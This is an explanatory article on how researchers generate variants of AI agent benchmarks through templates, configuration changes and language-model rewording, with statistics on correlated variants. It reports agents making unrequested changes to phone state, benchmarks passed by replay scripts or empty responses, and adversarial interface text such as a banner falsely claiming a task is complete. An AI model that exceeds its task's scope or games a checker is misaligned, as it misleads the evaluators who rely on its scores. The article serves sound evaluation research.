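# Generating variants of agent benchmarks with templates, programs and language models

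## What a benchmark variant is and three ways to make one

An agent benchmark is a set of tasks for testing AI agents, which are language models that act over many steps by calling software tools or operating an interface. Each task puts the agent in a software environment, such as a phone with a payment app or a repository of code, and a program checks at the end whether the agent completed it. Researchers use the share of tasks completed to compare models and judge whether a model is ready for a particular kind of work.

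In many benchmarks, the tasks never change and each one starts from the same state every time, so a program can score well by repeating a fixed sequence of actions. In *Computer Use at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, D'Oro, Silwal and colleagues (2026) used recordings of a leading model solving tasks in OSWorld, a benchmark of desktop computer work, to build a script that repeated the same clicks and keystrokes without reading the screen. The script scored 71.1%, compared with 70.6% for the model itself.

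One remedy is to test agents on variants. A variant is a changed copy of the original task (the canonical task) that an agent should still be able to solve and a program should still be able to check. Writing variants by hand is slow, so researchers generate them by filling templates with new values, using programs to change the environment, or having a language model rewrite parts of the task.

### The parts of an agent task

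*ReliabilityBench* (Gupta, 2026) defines an agent task as a description in natural language (the instruction), an initial state, a set of tools (or interface), and a verifier (the success checker) that takes the states before and after the agent's work and returns pass or fail.

In DigiWorld, the benchmark of simulated phone apps that D'Oro's team built, one example instruction is "Send $50 to Alice". The initial state is the app's database of accounts, contacts and past payments, and the screen on which the app opens. The agent receives screenshots and responds with taps, typing and scrolling. When it stops, the success checker runs database queries that compare the final state with the initial one. If Alice had already received $50 last month, a checker that read only the final state would find that payment and pass an agent that had done nothing.

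### Changing the task three ways

| Change | Example | Part that changes | Success checker |
|---|---|---|---|
| New values in a template | "Send $200 to Bob" | Instruction | Same code, new amount and recipient |
| New database, set by program | 50 contacts instead of 3 | Initial state | Same code, but expected answers may need recomputing |
| New theme, set by program | Dark mode instead of light | Interface | No change |
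| Rewording by a language model | "Alice needs fifty dollars from me, can you sort that out?" | Instruction | No change, if the meaning survived |

A task template is a task description with slots, here `Send $<amount> to <recipient>`. Its author writes the checker once with the same slots, so the same values fill the instruction and the checker's database query. AndroidWorld, a benchmark of Android phone tasks, fills its templates with random names, phone numbers and dates. Recording the seed, the number that fixes a random generator's choices, is enough to reproduce a variant. The initial state sometimes has to change to fit the new values. For example, the agent can't send $200 to Bob if the wallet holds only $120 or if Bob doesn't exist in the environment.

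Changing the environment by program keeps the instruction's wording the same but alters what the agent finds when it starts. Task values, data, appearance and starting screen can all vary independently, and one combination of the four is called a configuration. A new theme doesn't change the database, so the checker still works. Changing the database is riskier. The transfer checker still works because it compares the final state with the starting state, but a checker for "What is the account balance?" has to get the new correct answer from the new data. If the new contact list has two people called Alice, the instruction no longer identifies a single payee, even if the checker's code is correct.

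A language model, given only a prompt, can produce phrasings that no template author thought of. But it may also change the meaning of the task while the checker stays the same. If the model rewrites "Send $50 to Alice" as "Send Alice up to $50", an agent that sends $40 follows the instruction but fails the check.

Such slips are common enough to matter. In *From Untestable to Testable*, Terragni (2026) describes about 560,000 tests in which his group altered the inputs to three language models and compared the outputs. When the group inspected 937 apparent failures by hand, about 62% were real. Some of the rest arose because the alteration had changed the meaning, and others because two different outputs were both acceptable. These were language tasks such as sentiment analysis, so the figure may not apply to agents. Checking a database avoids much of the difficulty of comparing texts but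 does not address changes in meaning, so makers of such variants add some kind of review. In *Semantic Invariance in Agentic AI*, de Zarzà, de Curtò and colleagues (2026) validated their rewordings manually, while in AgentPerturb a second language model audits the edits.

### Metamorphic relations

Dark mode and a faithful rewording are semantics-preserving changes because they leave the correct outcome the same: Alice receives $50. "Send $200 to Bob" changes the correct outcome, but a program can work out the new one from the change. Both cases involve a metamorphic relation, a rule linking the outcomes of two related inputs.

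The idea comes from software testing. Chen, Cheung and Yiu (1998), in *Metamorphic Testing*, wanted to test programs whose correct output is hard to establish. For example, it is hard to confirm that a route through a large network is the shortest one. But if every link runs both ways, swapping the start and the destination must give the same distance, so a program that returns two different distances has a bug. In other cases, the outcome should change in a way that the tester can compute. Their example is a program that looks up numbers in a sorted list. If it reports that a number is at position k, then a search for the number just before it should return k − 1. They planted an error in such a program and gave it the list 4, 6, 10, 15, 18, 25, 40. It correctly found 25 in sixth place, but the error showed when it failed to find the numbers on either side, 18 and 40.

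*Bidirectional Empowerment of Metamorphic Testing and Large Language Models* (Zheng, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) gives a general definition of a metamorphic relation as one that holds over two or more inputs and their outputs. The tester starts with source inputs and builds follow-up inputs from them. A violation of the relation reveals a fault even if nobody knows which output was wrong.

Gupta applies this idea to agents with an "action metamorphic relation", which pairs a transformation of the task description with an expected relation between end states. Usually the expected relation is that the checker must return the same verdict. The agent may take a different path through the app and phrase its report differently, because only the end state counts. Benchmark makers also use the relation for a somewhat different purpose than Chen and colleagues did. They already have a checker for the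 canonical task, and they use the relation to adapt it to the variant. Terragni points out that a relation, once written, can be used for any number of tests.

Variants with a computable new outcome can expose a weakness that semantics-preserving ones miss, because an agent that recognises a task and repeats the remembered answer will still be right if the answer has not changed. De Silva, Patel and colleagues (2026) tested for this in *DiagnosticIQ*, using multiple-choice questions about industrial maintenance rather than agent tasks. They inverted the comparisons in each question's conditions, so that "greater than" became "less than", and added the option "None of the above", which was now correct. Claude Opus 4.6, which scored highest on the ordinary questions, still chose the old answer 63.4% of the time. None of the eight models tested picked the correct option on more than 24% of the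 inverted questions.

A single violation proves little about an agent, because agents sample their actions and two rollouts (complete attempts at one task) can end differently even when the task is unchanged. To measure how much the answers vary by chance, de Zarzà and colleagues include an "identity" transformation, which returns the problem unchanged.

### Cost, control, checker validity and diversity

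Making variants involves writing templates, configuration code or prompts, running a language model if it does the rewriting, and validating the results. Running agents on the variants is a separate expense that recurs with every evaluation, so a suite can be too expensive for most people to use even if its variants cost almost nothing to make. Gupta tested 20 tasks at three levels of rewording and two levels of tool failure, with two agent designs and two attempts at each combination, for a total of 480 rollouts per model. These rollouts cost 82 times as much with GPT-4o as with Gemini 2.0 Flash.

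Perturbation strength is the size of a change, on a scale fixed in advance or measured afterwards. Control of strength is the ability to choose that size before making the change. A program that raises the number of contacts from 3 to 50 gives this control, because its user can set the number directly. A request to a language model to rephrase something "heavily" has no such setting, so someone has to measure the size of the change afterwards.

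Checker validity is the degree to which a pass means that the agent did what the variant required, and a fail means that it did not. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, distinguish two conditions that affect it. Outcome validity holds when the result of the check truly indicates success. Task validity holds when the task is solvable if and only if the agent has the ability under test. They found that an agent returning empty responses passed 38% of the airline tasks in τ-bench, a customer-service benchmark, because some requests are deliberately impossible and the check counted doing nothing as correct. A careless generator can also break task validity, for example by drawing amounts larger than the wallet balance, which makes tasks impossible and lowers scores regardless of the agent's ability.

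Diversity, the extent to which variants differ in what they require of an agent, is the hardest of the four to measure. Differences in wording are a poor guide to it. In *AgentMercury* (2026), a study of generated business tasks, the task descriptions shared a template, and the distance between their texts revealed little about how the tasks differed. *AgentMercury* then described each task instead by which of 750 tools it gave the agent, and the tasks fell into clearly separate groups by business domain.

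Another approach is to look at which tasks are passed and failed together. *BenchScope* (2026) applies this to whole benchmarks. The average absolute correlation between tasks was 0.13 in the coding benchmark BigCodeBench and about 0.25 in the two benchmarks compared with it. Tasks in SWE-bench, which draws on real bug reports, follow the same routine: read the report, find the code, edit it and test it. Their results tend to move together. If separately written tasks overlap this much, variants of a single task will probably overlap more.

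### Why 200 variants can be worth 19

Suppose each task has n variants, an agent passes each one with probability s, and the results on any two variants of the same task have correlation r. If r = 0, the result on one variant gives no information about the result on another, and if r = 1, the agent passes either all of a task's variants or none of them.

The variance of a single outcome is s(1 − s). The variance of the number passed is n of these, plus a covariance of r·s(1 − s) for each of the n(n − 1) ordered pairs. Dividing by n² gives the variance of the success rate:

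s(1 − s)/n × [1 + (n − 1)r]

With m independent outcomes it would be s(1 − s)/m. Setting the two equal and solving for m gives the effective number of variants:

m = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

*When More Sampling Hurts* (2026) contains the same proof for repeated samples from a language model. Statisticians call the factor 1 + (n − 1)r the design effect. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) traces it to Kish's 1965 work on surveys that sample people in clusters.

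With 10 tasks, 20 variants of each and r = 0.5, the design effect is 1 + 19 × 0.5 = 10.5. The 20 variants of one task are therefore equivalent to 20/10.5, or about 1.9, independent tasks. If the 10 tasks are unrelated, all 200 variants are equivalent to about 19 independent tasks. For an agent that passes half of the variants, the 95% margin of error is about 22 percentage points, compared with about 7 for 200 independent tasks.

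Generating more variants per task barely helps. As n grows, the effective number per task approaches 1/r, which is 2 here, so the effective total for these ten tasks can never exceed 20. Five variants per task already give 16.7 with a quarter of the runs. Spreading the same 200 runs over 40 tasks with five variants each would give about 67. *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues, 2025) gives the same advice for repeated attempts. In its example, which uses 400 runs either way, 100 tasks with four attempts each give a standard error 68% lower than 10 tasks with 40 attempts each.

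A value of 0.5 for r is plausible, though perhaps high for variants that differ a good deal. Mustahsan's team measured the correlation between repeated attempts at the same question in GAIA, a benchmark of questions that require reasoning and tool use, and found values from 0.304 to 0.774 depending on the model and the difficulty level. Attempts at different variants of a task should correlate no more strongly than repeated attempts at the same task, because the variants also differ from each other.

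De Silva and colleagues report a more extreme case. They generated 5,180 of their maintenance questions from 118 rules, about 44 per rule, and measured a correlation within rules of about 0.90. The formula gives an effective sample size of about 130, which is probably too low. When they computed confidence intervals with the rule as the unit, the intervals were 3.2 times as wide as the naive ones, which corresponds to a design effect of about 10 and an effective sample size near 500. Both estimates are at most about a tenth of 5,180.

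The loss matters most when the claim is that something never happens. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates how many harmless responses it takes to certify a model as safe. If the model's true rate of harm is one percent, requiring 299 harmless responses in a row keeps the chance of wrongly certifying it below five percent, provided the trials are approximately independent. Rewording fifteen prompts twenty times each would produce 300 trials, but they would not meet that condition.

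The formula assumes the same correlation for every pair of variants, but real correlations vary. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) avoids this assumption by calculating the standard error from the actual scores in each cluster. If those scores agree perfectly, the cluster counts as a single observation. Tasks can also be related to each other. D'Oro and colleagues note that tasks in one app share menus and navigation, which would lower the 19 further.

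The effective number indicates only how well the variants predict success on new tasks of the same kind. To find out whether rewording hurts an agent on these ten tasks, one can compare each variant with its own canonical task. A strong correlation helps in that comparison, because differences in difficulty between tasks cancel out. The value of r also depends on the agent as well as on the variants. An agent unaffected by wording will pass or fail all the rewordings of a task together, so r will be close to 1 even if the rewordings are very different from one another. A high r from one agent may therefore mean that the variants are nearly identical or that wording doesn't affect the agent. Distinguishing the two requires results from other agents or a look at the variants themselves.

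## Task templates: AndroidWorld and τ²-bench

*AndroidWorld* (Rawles, Clinckemaillie and colleagues, 2024) has 116 task templates for 20 Android apps, including a calendar, an expense tracker and a text-message app. Each task that changes something on the phone is a Python class with four methods, which generate parameter values, set up the phone, check the result and clean up afterwards.

### A calendar event from seed to teardown

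One template asks the agent to create an event in the app Simple Calendar Pro. A run begins with a seed, which the parameter method uses to draw a date, an hour, a title, a description and a duration. Suppose it draws October 20, 2023 at 14h, with the title "Budget review", the description "Bring the draft figures" and a duration of 60 minutes. These values form one record, `event`.

AndroidWorld then prepares the phone, an emulator (a program that behaves like a real device) with fixed versions of Android and every app. It sets the clock to 15:34 UTC on October 15, 2023, so that "this Tuesday" means the same date in every run. The task's set-up method puts the app's data into a known state. In the text-message task, it empties the message database. In a task about deleting calendar events, it adds the events to delete and others that should stay.

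Next, the values from `event` go into the instruction. The agent then taps and types until it declares the task finished or reaches a step limit, typically twice the number of steps a person needed. The checker calls `event_exists(event)` to look for the event in the calendar app's data. Finally, the teardown method removes what the run left behind so that it can't affect the next task.

With another seed, the same code generates an instruction and a check for a different event. Both use the same record, so the checker always tests the task that the instruction describes. The checker reads stored data, so it doesn't depend on how the calendar looks. A checker that compared the final screen with a saved screenshot would need a new screenshot for every date. According to Rawles and colleagues, writing checks that stay valid for all values takes far more effort than generating the values.

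The text-message task starts with an empty database because its checker passes if a message with the right number and text exists. If one were left over from an earlier run, an agent that did nothing would pass. For a few tasks, reading stored data is impractical. The timer task, for example, checks the digits on the screen, so a redesign of the clock app could break the check.

For tasks that ask a question, such as "What events do I have on {date}?", AndroidWorld works out the expected answer from the initial state, using a function that returns a field, counts entries or adds them up. It also fills the calendar with unrelated events. One of these on the date in question would make the expected answer incomplete, so the template has an exclusion condition that keeps them off that date.

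Because each check works independently, a template can also combine two tasks. In one such template, the agent must write a note and send its content by text message. The score is the average of the file check and the message check, so an agent that only writes the note gets 0.5.

### Templates and instances

Older benchmarks also used templates. MiniWoB++, a collection of small synthetic web pages, could generate unlimited random tasks. Rawles and colleagues compared several benchmarks by their number of templates and the average number of instances (concrete tasks) per template. The last two columns below are calculated from their figures. The effective number uses the formula for correlated variants, with a correlation of 0.5 within each template and none between templates.

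| Benchmark | Setting | Templates | Instances per template | Total instances | Effective number |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OSWorld | Desktop apps | 369 | 1 | 369 | 369 |
| WebArena | Simulated websites | 241 | 3.3 | about 800 | about 370 |
| WorkArena | Enterprise software | 29 | 622.4 | about 18,000 | about 58 |
| AndroidWorld | Android apps | 116 | unlimited | unlimited | at most 232 |
| MiniWoB++ | Synthetic web pages | 114 | unlimited | unlimited | at most 228 |

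WorkArena has more than 20 times as many instances as WebArena, but on this assumption its effective number of instances for predicting success on new tasks is less than a sixth of WebArena's. The true correlation surely differs between benchmarks, but WorkArena has so few templates that it would overtake WebArena only if its own correlation were very low. An unlimited supply of instances does make a benchmark much harder to pass by replaying a recording, which a large effective number doesn't guarantee. For example, D'Oro's team beat OSWorld, which has one instance per template, with a blind script.

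Moving templates to a new setting can make some of them unsolvable. Rawles and colleagues adapted MiniWoB++ to the phone by giving its tasks the same set-up and checking methods as their own tasks, and then tried every task by hand. They kept 92 and dropped others, including one that required chasing a moving circle, which people can't do on an emulator, and several in which dragging an object scrolled the page instead.

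### The 2024 robustness study

Rawles and colleagues used the templates to test how much parameter values affect an agent. Their agent, M3A, ran on GPT-4 Turbo and read the screen as a list of interface elements. With three different seeds, it completed 27.6%, 26.3% and 33.2% of the tasks.

Those totals alone don't show that the values mattered. At a success rate of 29% on 116 tasks, chance can produce a standard deviation of up to 4.2 percentage points between runs, and the three results vary no more than that.

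A closer test of five tasks gives better evidence. M3A attempted each task 20 times with one fixed seed and 20 times with varied seeds. With the fixed seed, it never succeeded at adding an expense or editing a note, so both tasks looked beyond its ability. With varied seeds, it succeeded at both fairly often, and the differences were statistically significant.

This happened because of what the seeds had selected. The expense app displays its categories in a row that scrolls sideways. "Housing" and "Social" are visible without scrolling, but "Food" and "Other" are off the screen, and M3A did not discover that it could scroll. In the note task, the seed determines whether the agent must add text at the top, add it at the bottom or replace the existing text. Replacing text is harder because the agent must long-press, select and delete before typing.

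New values can therefore change how difficult a task is, even when they look interchangeable. Suppose half of the expense categories are off the screen and the generator picks each category equally often. An agent that can't scroll but does everything else correctly has a true success rate of 50% on this template, yet it scores either 0% or 100% on any single seed, however many times it tries. Rawles and colleagues recommend reporting the mean across seeds. That mean still depends on how the generator picks values. If it picked an off-screen category such as "Food" more often, the same agent would get a lower score.

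### How current agents score

M3A's best published score was 30.6%, and two software engineers who attempted the tasks scored 80%. As of November 9, 2026, the public leaderboard listed five systems at 100%, each from a single trial. In *Do Multi-Agents Dream of Electric Screens?*, Favreau, Lo and colleagues (2026) tested their system more thoroughly, using three seeds chosen in advance and never used during development. The system succeeded in 98.0% of attempts, solving 94.0% of the tasks with all three seeds and every task with at least one.

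These percentages correspond to seven failures in 348 attempts, each on a different task, so there is little sign of the blind spots that M3A had. An earlier version of the system was less consistent, averaging 83.2% over two seeds and solving 17 of the 116 tasks with one seed but not the other. Each seed got only one attempt per task, so some of those 17 differences may come from chance in the agent's choices rather than from the new values.

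### Composing tasks from separate faults

Putting new values into a template leaves the structure of a task largely the same, while composition changes the structure by joining small, tested pieces. τ²-bench, the successor to the customer-service benchmark τ-bench, uses composition to generate technical-support tasks for a phone company. A second language model plays the customer and has its own tools for inspecting and changing a simulated phone. The agent can look up the account, but it has to tell the customer how to make most repairs.

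Barres, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *τ²-Bench*, build these tasks from atomic subtasks, each of which is one problem, such as airplane mode being on. A subtask has three kinds of function:

- initialization functions, which create the problem
- solution functions, which are the tool calls that fix it
- assertion functions, which test whether the final state is right.

To compose a task, a program selects subtasks and joins their lists of functions. One of the resulting tasks combines airplane mode with a SIM card that has come loose. The customer reports that the phone has shown "No Service" for hours, and the only assertion is that the phone must end up connected. The following table works through the solution:

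| Step | Airplane mode | SIM card | Service | Assertion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After initialization | On | Loose | None | Fails |
| `toggle_airplane_mode()` | Off | Loose | None | Fails |
| `reseat_sim_card()` | Off | In place | Connected | Passes |

The generator checks that the assertions hold after it applies all the solution functions, which shows that the task is solvable. It also checks that the task isn't solved any earlier. If turning off airplane mode had been enough to restore service, the loose SIM card would not have needed fixing, and the task would have been easier than its two faults suggest.

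Some faults can't occur together or are alternatives to each other. Barres and colleagues put these in the same group, and the generator takes at most one subtask from each group. As an invented example, suppose one group contains only "airplane mode on", and another contains "SIM card loose" and "SIM card missing". The first group offers two choices (the fault or nothing) and the second offers three. That makes 2 × 3 = 6 combinations, or five tasks after removing the one with no fault:

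1. airplane mode on
2. SIM card loose
3. SIM card missing
4. airplane mode on and SIM card loose
5. airplane mode on and SIM card missing.

No task has the SIM card both loose and missing. In general, groups of sizes n₁, n₂, …, nₖ give (1 + n₁)(1 + n₂)…(1 + nₖ) − 1 tasks.

τ²-bench has 15 groups, so free combination would give at least 2¹⁵ − 1 = 32,767 tasks even with one subtask per group. The actual total is 2,285. The likely reason is that each customer calls about one of three problems (no service, mobile data or picture messages), and only some of the faults are relevant to each.

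Barres and colleagues then chose 114 tasks, aiming to balance the three types of problem and the number of subtasks. The number of subtasks, which ranges from two to nine in this sample, gives a rough measure of difficulty before any agent has tried the task. In the 2025 tests, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini did worse as this number rose, and they solved almost none of the tasks that needed more than seven actions. The type of problem may account for part of the decline, because all ten tasks with eight or nine subtasks concern picture messages and no service task has more than five.

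The assertions check the state of the phone rather than the conversation, so the same tasks also work without a customer. When Barres and colleagues gave the agent all the tools and a written summary of the problem, the success rate rose by 18 points for GPT-4.1 and 25 points for o4-mini. The initial states and assertions were the same, so the comparison separates the difficulty of guiding a customer from that of finding the fault.

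An agent can fail a solvable task if the simulated customer makes a mistake, such as contradicting its own goal. Annotators reviewed 50 telecom conversations and found customer errors in 16%, and in 6% the error made the task impossible to complete. The rates were 40% and 12% for the older retail tasks, where the customer has no tools and only follows written instructions. The telecom customer's phone tools limit what it can do, which probably explains much of the improvement. A 6% rate of impossible conversations is still large enough to matter when comparing two good agents.

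### Generating the state and the checks together

In the telecom tasks, every fault needs fixing. Office work is less straightforward, because whether an agent should keep, repair or replace something depends on what is already there. ClawForge generates such tasks for agents that work by typing commands. Lai, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *ClawForge*, start from a scenario template and fill slots such as the city, recipient and due date. From the same scenario, the generator produces:

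- the initial state
- the instruction
- a reference sequence of commands, obtained by carrying out the intended work in that state
- the checks, which test the final state and side effects such as sent emails
- a description of the task for later analysis.

Two of the generated tasks show why these parts need to match. In one, which involves preparations for a release in Seattle, the task board contains an outdated follow-up item. The agent must retire it, create the correct one and schedule the matching meeting. The agent fails if it leaves the old item in place or removes it without creating a replacement.

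In the other, work on a release in New York is half finished. The follow-up item and the meeting already exist and are correct. The agent should leave them alone, write the missing handoff file and email a recap. It fails if it creates the follow-up item again.

Both environments begin with a release item on the board, but the agent should retire it in Seattle and keep it in New York. If someone edited the initial state by hand and forgot to update the checks, a correct agent could fail. Generating the initial state and the checks from one scenario prevents this mismatch, although a mistake in the scenario would still appear in every task made from it.

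The benchmark has 362 tasks from 17 scenarios, about 21 each. The best of seven models, Claude Opus 4.6, passed 45.3% of them. Results varied widely between scenarios. Most models passed at least 90% of the tasks that only required noticing that the work was already done. No model passed more than 17.4% of tasks like the Seattle one. Pass rates differed most between models on tasks like the New York one, from 17% for Kimi-K2.5 to 90% for Opus 4.6. Models that didn't check the existing state tended to create duplicates. The scenarios share the same kinds of slot, so the differences between them probably come from their structure rather than from the choice of city or recipient.

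τ²-bench and ClawForge store a reference solution with each task, so a program can test whether a new combination is solvable. AndroidWorld's classes have no solution method, and D'Oro and colleagues criticise the benchmark for not checking every configuration in advance.

### Making written answers checkable

An agent can write the same answer to a question in many forms, so AndroidWorld specifies the format in the instruction. One calendar question requires titles only, separated by commas, and a question about sports activities requires a single integer. The checker can then compare the text or number with the expected answer.

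Wu, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *MobileGym*, argue that matching free text can reject a correct answer in an unexpected format, and can accept a wrong one if the agent includes its reasoning and the right answer appears somewhere in it. MobileGym, a simulated phone that runs in a web browser, avoids both errors with a form called the AnswerSheet, which the agent opens like any other app and fills in.

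Each field has a type, such as a number, a choice from a list or a line of text, and a rule for comparing the entry with the expected answer. If the temperature in Beijing is 34°C, an agent answering in free text could write "34°C", "34 degrees" or "about 34 Celsius", and a checker would have to recognise them all. With a number field, the agent enters 34 and the checker tests whether it is within a set tolerance of the expected value. The field holds only one number, so the agent can't hedge with "33 or 34". Other rules compare dates, times and durations, and some fields accept several entries for questions with more than one answer.

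Each field in the form has a hint about the format, such as "Temperature (Celsius, integer)", and an agent that knows the answer but types "34°C" is marked wrong. So is one that enters "tomorrow" where the form requires a calendar date. Wu and colleagues treat these as failures to follow instructions, which is reasonable if the test is meant to include that ability. If it is meant to measure only whether the agent can look up a temperature, the form causes correct answers to be marked wrong. Tasks that require the form allow 15 extra steps because using it takes time.

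MobileGym has 416 templates, 256 for testing and 160 for training. It varies each one in up to three ways. It can choose between equivalent wordings of the instruction, draw new values for the slots and change the initial data, such as the contacts or order history. Some values come from the current state of the phone, so the task can refer to things that exist there. This gives more than 27,000 instances, an average of about 65 per template, not counting templates that draw from continuous ranges.

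The best of nine agents, Gemini 3.1 Pro, completed 58.8% of the test tasks, and the weakest completed 9.4%. The open-source models attempted every template four times with new values.

MobileGym can also detect changes that nobody asked for. A check such as `event_exists` would pass an agent that created the right event but also sent someone an unwanted message. In MobileGym, a template specifies which changes the task permits, and a program compares the complete state of the phone before and after the attempt. Unexpected changes occurred in 4.7% to 14.5% of attempts, depending on the agent. More capable agents did not consistently make fewer of them. Qwen3.6-Plus completed more than twice as many tasks as any of the open-source models but had the highest rate of unexpected changes. Checkers can also be wrong for other reasons, and a template repeats such an error in all of its instances.

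### The work behind a template

Generating another instance from an existing template takes almost no effort. Most of the effort goes into writing the template and, before that, building an environment whose state a program can set and read.

Wu and colleagues report that building MobileGym's 28 apps took about 60 person-days, with coding agents writing much of the software. An everyday app such as a messenger typically took three to four days, and a simple system app less than one. One developer and a coding agent then added 30 tasks in about eight hours, or 16 minutes per task, including design, the checker, automated tests and a person carrying out each task from start to finish. About 80% of the new tasks were usable after human review, and the others needed another round of changes. These tasks were added to a mature system, so a team starting from nothing should expect to spend far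 more time per task.

Rawles and colleagues had a language model draft new question templates for AndroidWorld as structured data. The drafts contained invented fields, missing fields and vague instructions, and more complex templates had more errors. Correcting a draft could still be quicker than writing a template from scratch. For τ²-bench, language models wrote the first versions of the databases, tools and tests, which people then corrected. Barres and colleagues say that adding new domains still relies heavily on human experts, and Lai and colleagues say future work should reduce the manual effort of defining scenarios.

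Human review is still important because a fault in a template affects every task it generates. Six volunteers with programming experience worked through AndroidWorld's tasks during development and found more than 30 bugs.

### What templates leave fixed

A template varies only what its author has made variable. In AndroidWorld, this usually excludes the wording. Every instance of the calendar task, for example, uses the same sentences with different values. Developers can exploit the fixed wording without knowing which values will come up. Favreau and colleagues kept their three test seeds separate, but they improved their system on other seeds of the same 116 tasks, and the wording of the instruction triggers a few of the improvements. Their score of 98.0% therefore shows that the system can handle new values in familiar instructions, but it is weaker evidence that the system can handle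 new instructions. On the phone version of MiniWoB++, which they never used during development, the final system scored 7.1 points higher than the initial one (95% confidence interval −0.5 to 14.7).

MobileGym's alternative wordings help, but its harder tasks have only two or three alternatives each. Composition is limited too, because the 2,285 telecom tasks can only combine faults that someone has already written. The company in those tasks also has just four customers, nine phone lines and five plans.

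Templates also leave out events that the environment doesn't model. MobileGym's apps have no live recommendations, fraud checks or sudden delays unless someone adds them to the simulated state.

The interface is usually fixed as well. AndroidWorld keeps the same version of every app so that runs are reproducible, and changing the seed never moves a button or changes a colour. So Rawles and colleagues had to test the effect of layout by running the whole benchmark on a different emulated phone, a Pixel 5 with Android 12. M3A scored 28.4%, which was within its range across seeds.

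## Interfaces changed by configuration: OpenApps and WebPageBench

Switching to a different phone changes many features of the interface at once and limits the researcher to the features that phone has. To change one feature at a time, researchers have built their own apps and put the design in configuration files instead of in the code.

### Six apps described by text files

Ullrich, Su and colleagues (2025), in *OpenApps*, built a calendar, a messenger, a to-do list, a map, a shop and a code editor in Python. Agents use them in a web browser by clicking, typing and scrolling. Each app takes its appearance and data from YAML, a plain-text format for settings. A much shortened calendar file could look like this:

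```
style:
  colors:
    background: '#ffffff'
  typography:
    base_font_size: '16px'
events:
  - title: Team lunch
    date: 2025-07-22
```

Changing `background` can make the calendar dark, and adding entries under `events` makes it fuller. The configuration files cover everything in the apps, so they also serve as the initial state, and every run starts from a fresh copy.

A user can also change a setting for one run without editing a file. Facebook Research's *Building Blocks for Digital Agents Research*, which documents OpenApps, gives a one-line command that renames the to-do list "Super Todo". OpenApps also has ready-made variations. Ullrich's team tested eight versions of the apps: the default, a dark theme, a black-and-white theme, a hard-to-read brush font, German text, long descriptions, misleading descriptions and adversarial descriptions, such as a banner stating that the task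 is complete.

Some settings are numbers, such as font size, so a user can choose exactly how large a change to make. The ready-made variations have no common scale, so nobody can tell in advance whether German text is a bigger change than a dark theme.

### Rewarding only the exact target state

The success checker in OpenApps compares the complete state of the apps, s, with a target state:

r = 1 if s = s_target, and 0 otherwise

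Suppose the to-do list contains "Answer emails" and "Water plants", and the agent must add "Buy milk". The target is a list of all three items, with everything else unchanged. An agent that adds the milk but deletes "Water plants" scores 0.

Exact equality works badly when a task has several acceptable results. One sample instruction is to create a calendar entry for Christmas shopping on the 14th, but it gives no month or exact title. Two agents could create different but reasonable entries, and at most one would match the target. Ullrich and colleagues used explicit instructions in the main experiments, which reduces this problem.

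### How much the scores really moved

The study used 15 tasks of only a few steps each. Ullrich and colleagues applied one variation at a time to all six apps and ran seven agents, with three random seeds per task. Multiplying 15 tasks by 8 configurations, 3 seeds and 7 agents gives 2,520 runs, so their total of more than 10,000 must include extra repeats and side experiments.

Their most striking result concerns Kimi-VL-3B, a small open model, whose success rate ranged from 63% in one version of the apps to 4% in another. These averages leave out every task that the model never solved in any version. With all 15 tasks included, the results for five of the agents were:

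| Agent | Default version | Worst version | Best version |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 78% | 78% (default) | 84% (brush font) |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 75% | 69% (dark theme) | 82% (German) |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 41% | 5% (dark theme) | 43% (brush font) |
| Kimi-VL-3B | 21% | 2% (German, adversarial) | 29% (black and white) |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 8% | 2% (German) | 23% (misleading) |

Removing the tasks on which a model never succeeded multiplies all of its averages by 15/k, where k is the number of the 15 tasks that remain. Kimi's best score rose from 29% to 63%, which suggests that about seven tasks remained. Its best version is still about 15 times as good as its worst, but the difference between them grows from 27 percentage points to 59. One reason to remove such tasks is that a task an agent can never do gives no information about which interface is harder. However, Kimi's new averages cover only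 about half of the tasks. GPT-4o succeeded at least once on nearly all of them, so the averages for the two models cover different sets of tasks.

Chance also widens these ranges, because the best and worst of eight noisy scores will differ even if the interface has no effect. Kimi averaged about 13.5% across the eight versions. With three runs of 15 tasks, each version's score would have a standard deviation of at most √(0.135 × 0.865 / 45), or 5.1 points. The expected gap between the highest and lowest of eight such scores is 2.85 standard deviations, or about 15 points. Kimi's gap of 27 points is too large to be due to chance alone.

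The same calculation, using each model's success rates on the individual tasks, gives an expected gap of about 10 points for GPT-4o and 14 for Claude, compared with actual gaps of 6 and 13. Some tasks had more than three runs, which would lower the expected gaps, but there is little sign that the variations changed either model's average.

Results for single tasks are much noisier. Four of the agents went from 0% to 100% on at least one task, depending on the version. Consider an agent that has a 50% chance of completing a task in every version and gets three attempts at each. The probability of three failures in at least one version and three successes in at least one other is

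1 − 2(7/8)⁸ + (6/8)⁸ ≈ 0.41

An agent with five such tasks would therefore have a 93% chance of showing at least one swing from 0% to 100%, even if the interface made no difference.

Some of the swings are certainly real. UI-TARS, which sees only screenshots, removed a saved place from the map in 93% of attempts in the default version and in none with the dark theme. In a test at different screen resolutions, its success rate at 1920 × 1080 pixels was 6% with the dark theme and 69% with the default, while at 1280 × 720 the rates were 61% and 63%. The failure seems to occur only with both a dark theme and a high resolution, so changing one setting at a time could easily miss it. DigiWorld, which varies several settings together, can find more failures of this kind.

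The eight versions also mix different kinds of change. Kimi did worst with German text and adversarial descriptions, which test whether it can read German and ignore false statements. Across the default and the three changes in appearance, its scores ranged only from 12% to 29%. Qwen2.5-VL scored highest with misleading descriptions, which should have made the tasks harder.

Ullrich and colleagues also tested more ordinary changes, using popular web fonts, colour palettes and languages, on three tasks of adding to-do items. GPT-4o succeeded every time when it received a text outline of the page along with the screenshot, and never with the screenshot alone. UI-TARS had a perfect score in every version except the one with the Roboto font, where it scored 33%. With so few tasks, that lower score could be due to chance.

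### Replacing a single control

A calendar works the same way in dark colours as in light ones. Real websites also differ in their controls. For example, one travel site has a calendar to click on, while another has a box for typing the date. *WebPageBench* (Emelyanov, Tikhonova and colleagues, 2026) makes the type of control a setting. It includes six Russian-language mock sites: a marketplace, a bookstore, a grocery service, a rail ticket office, a hotel search and a document cabinet.

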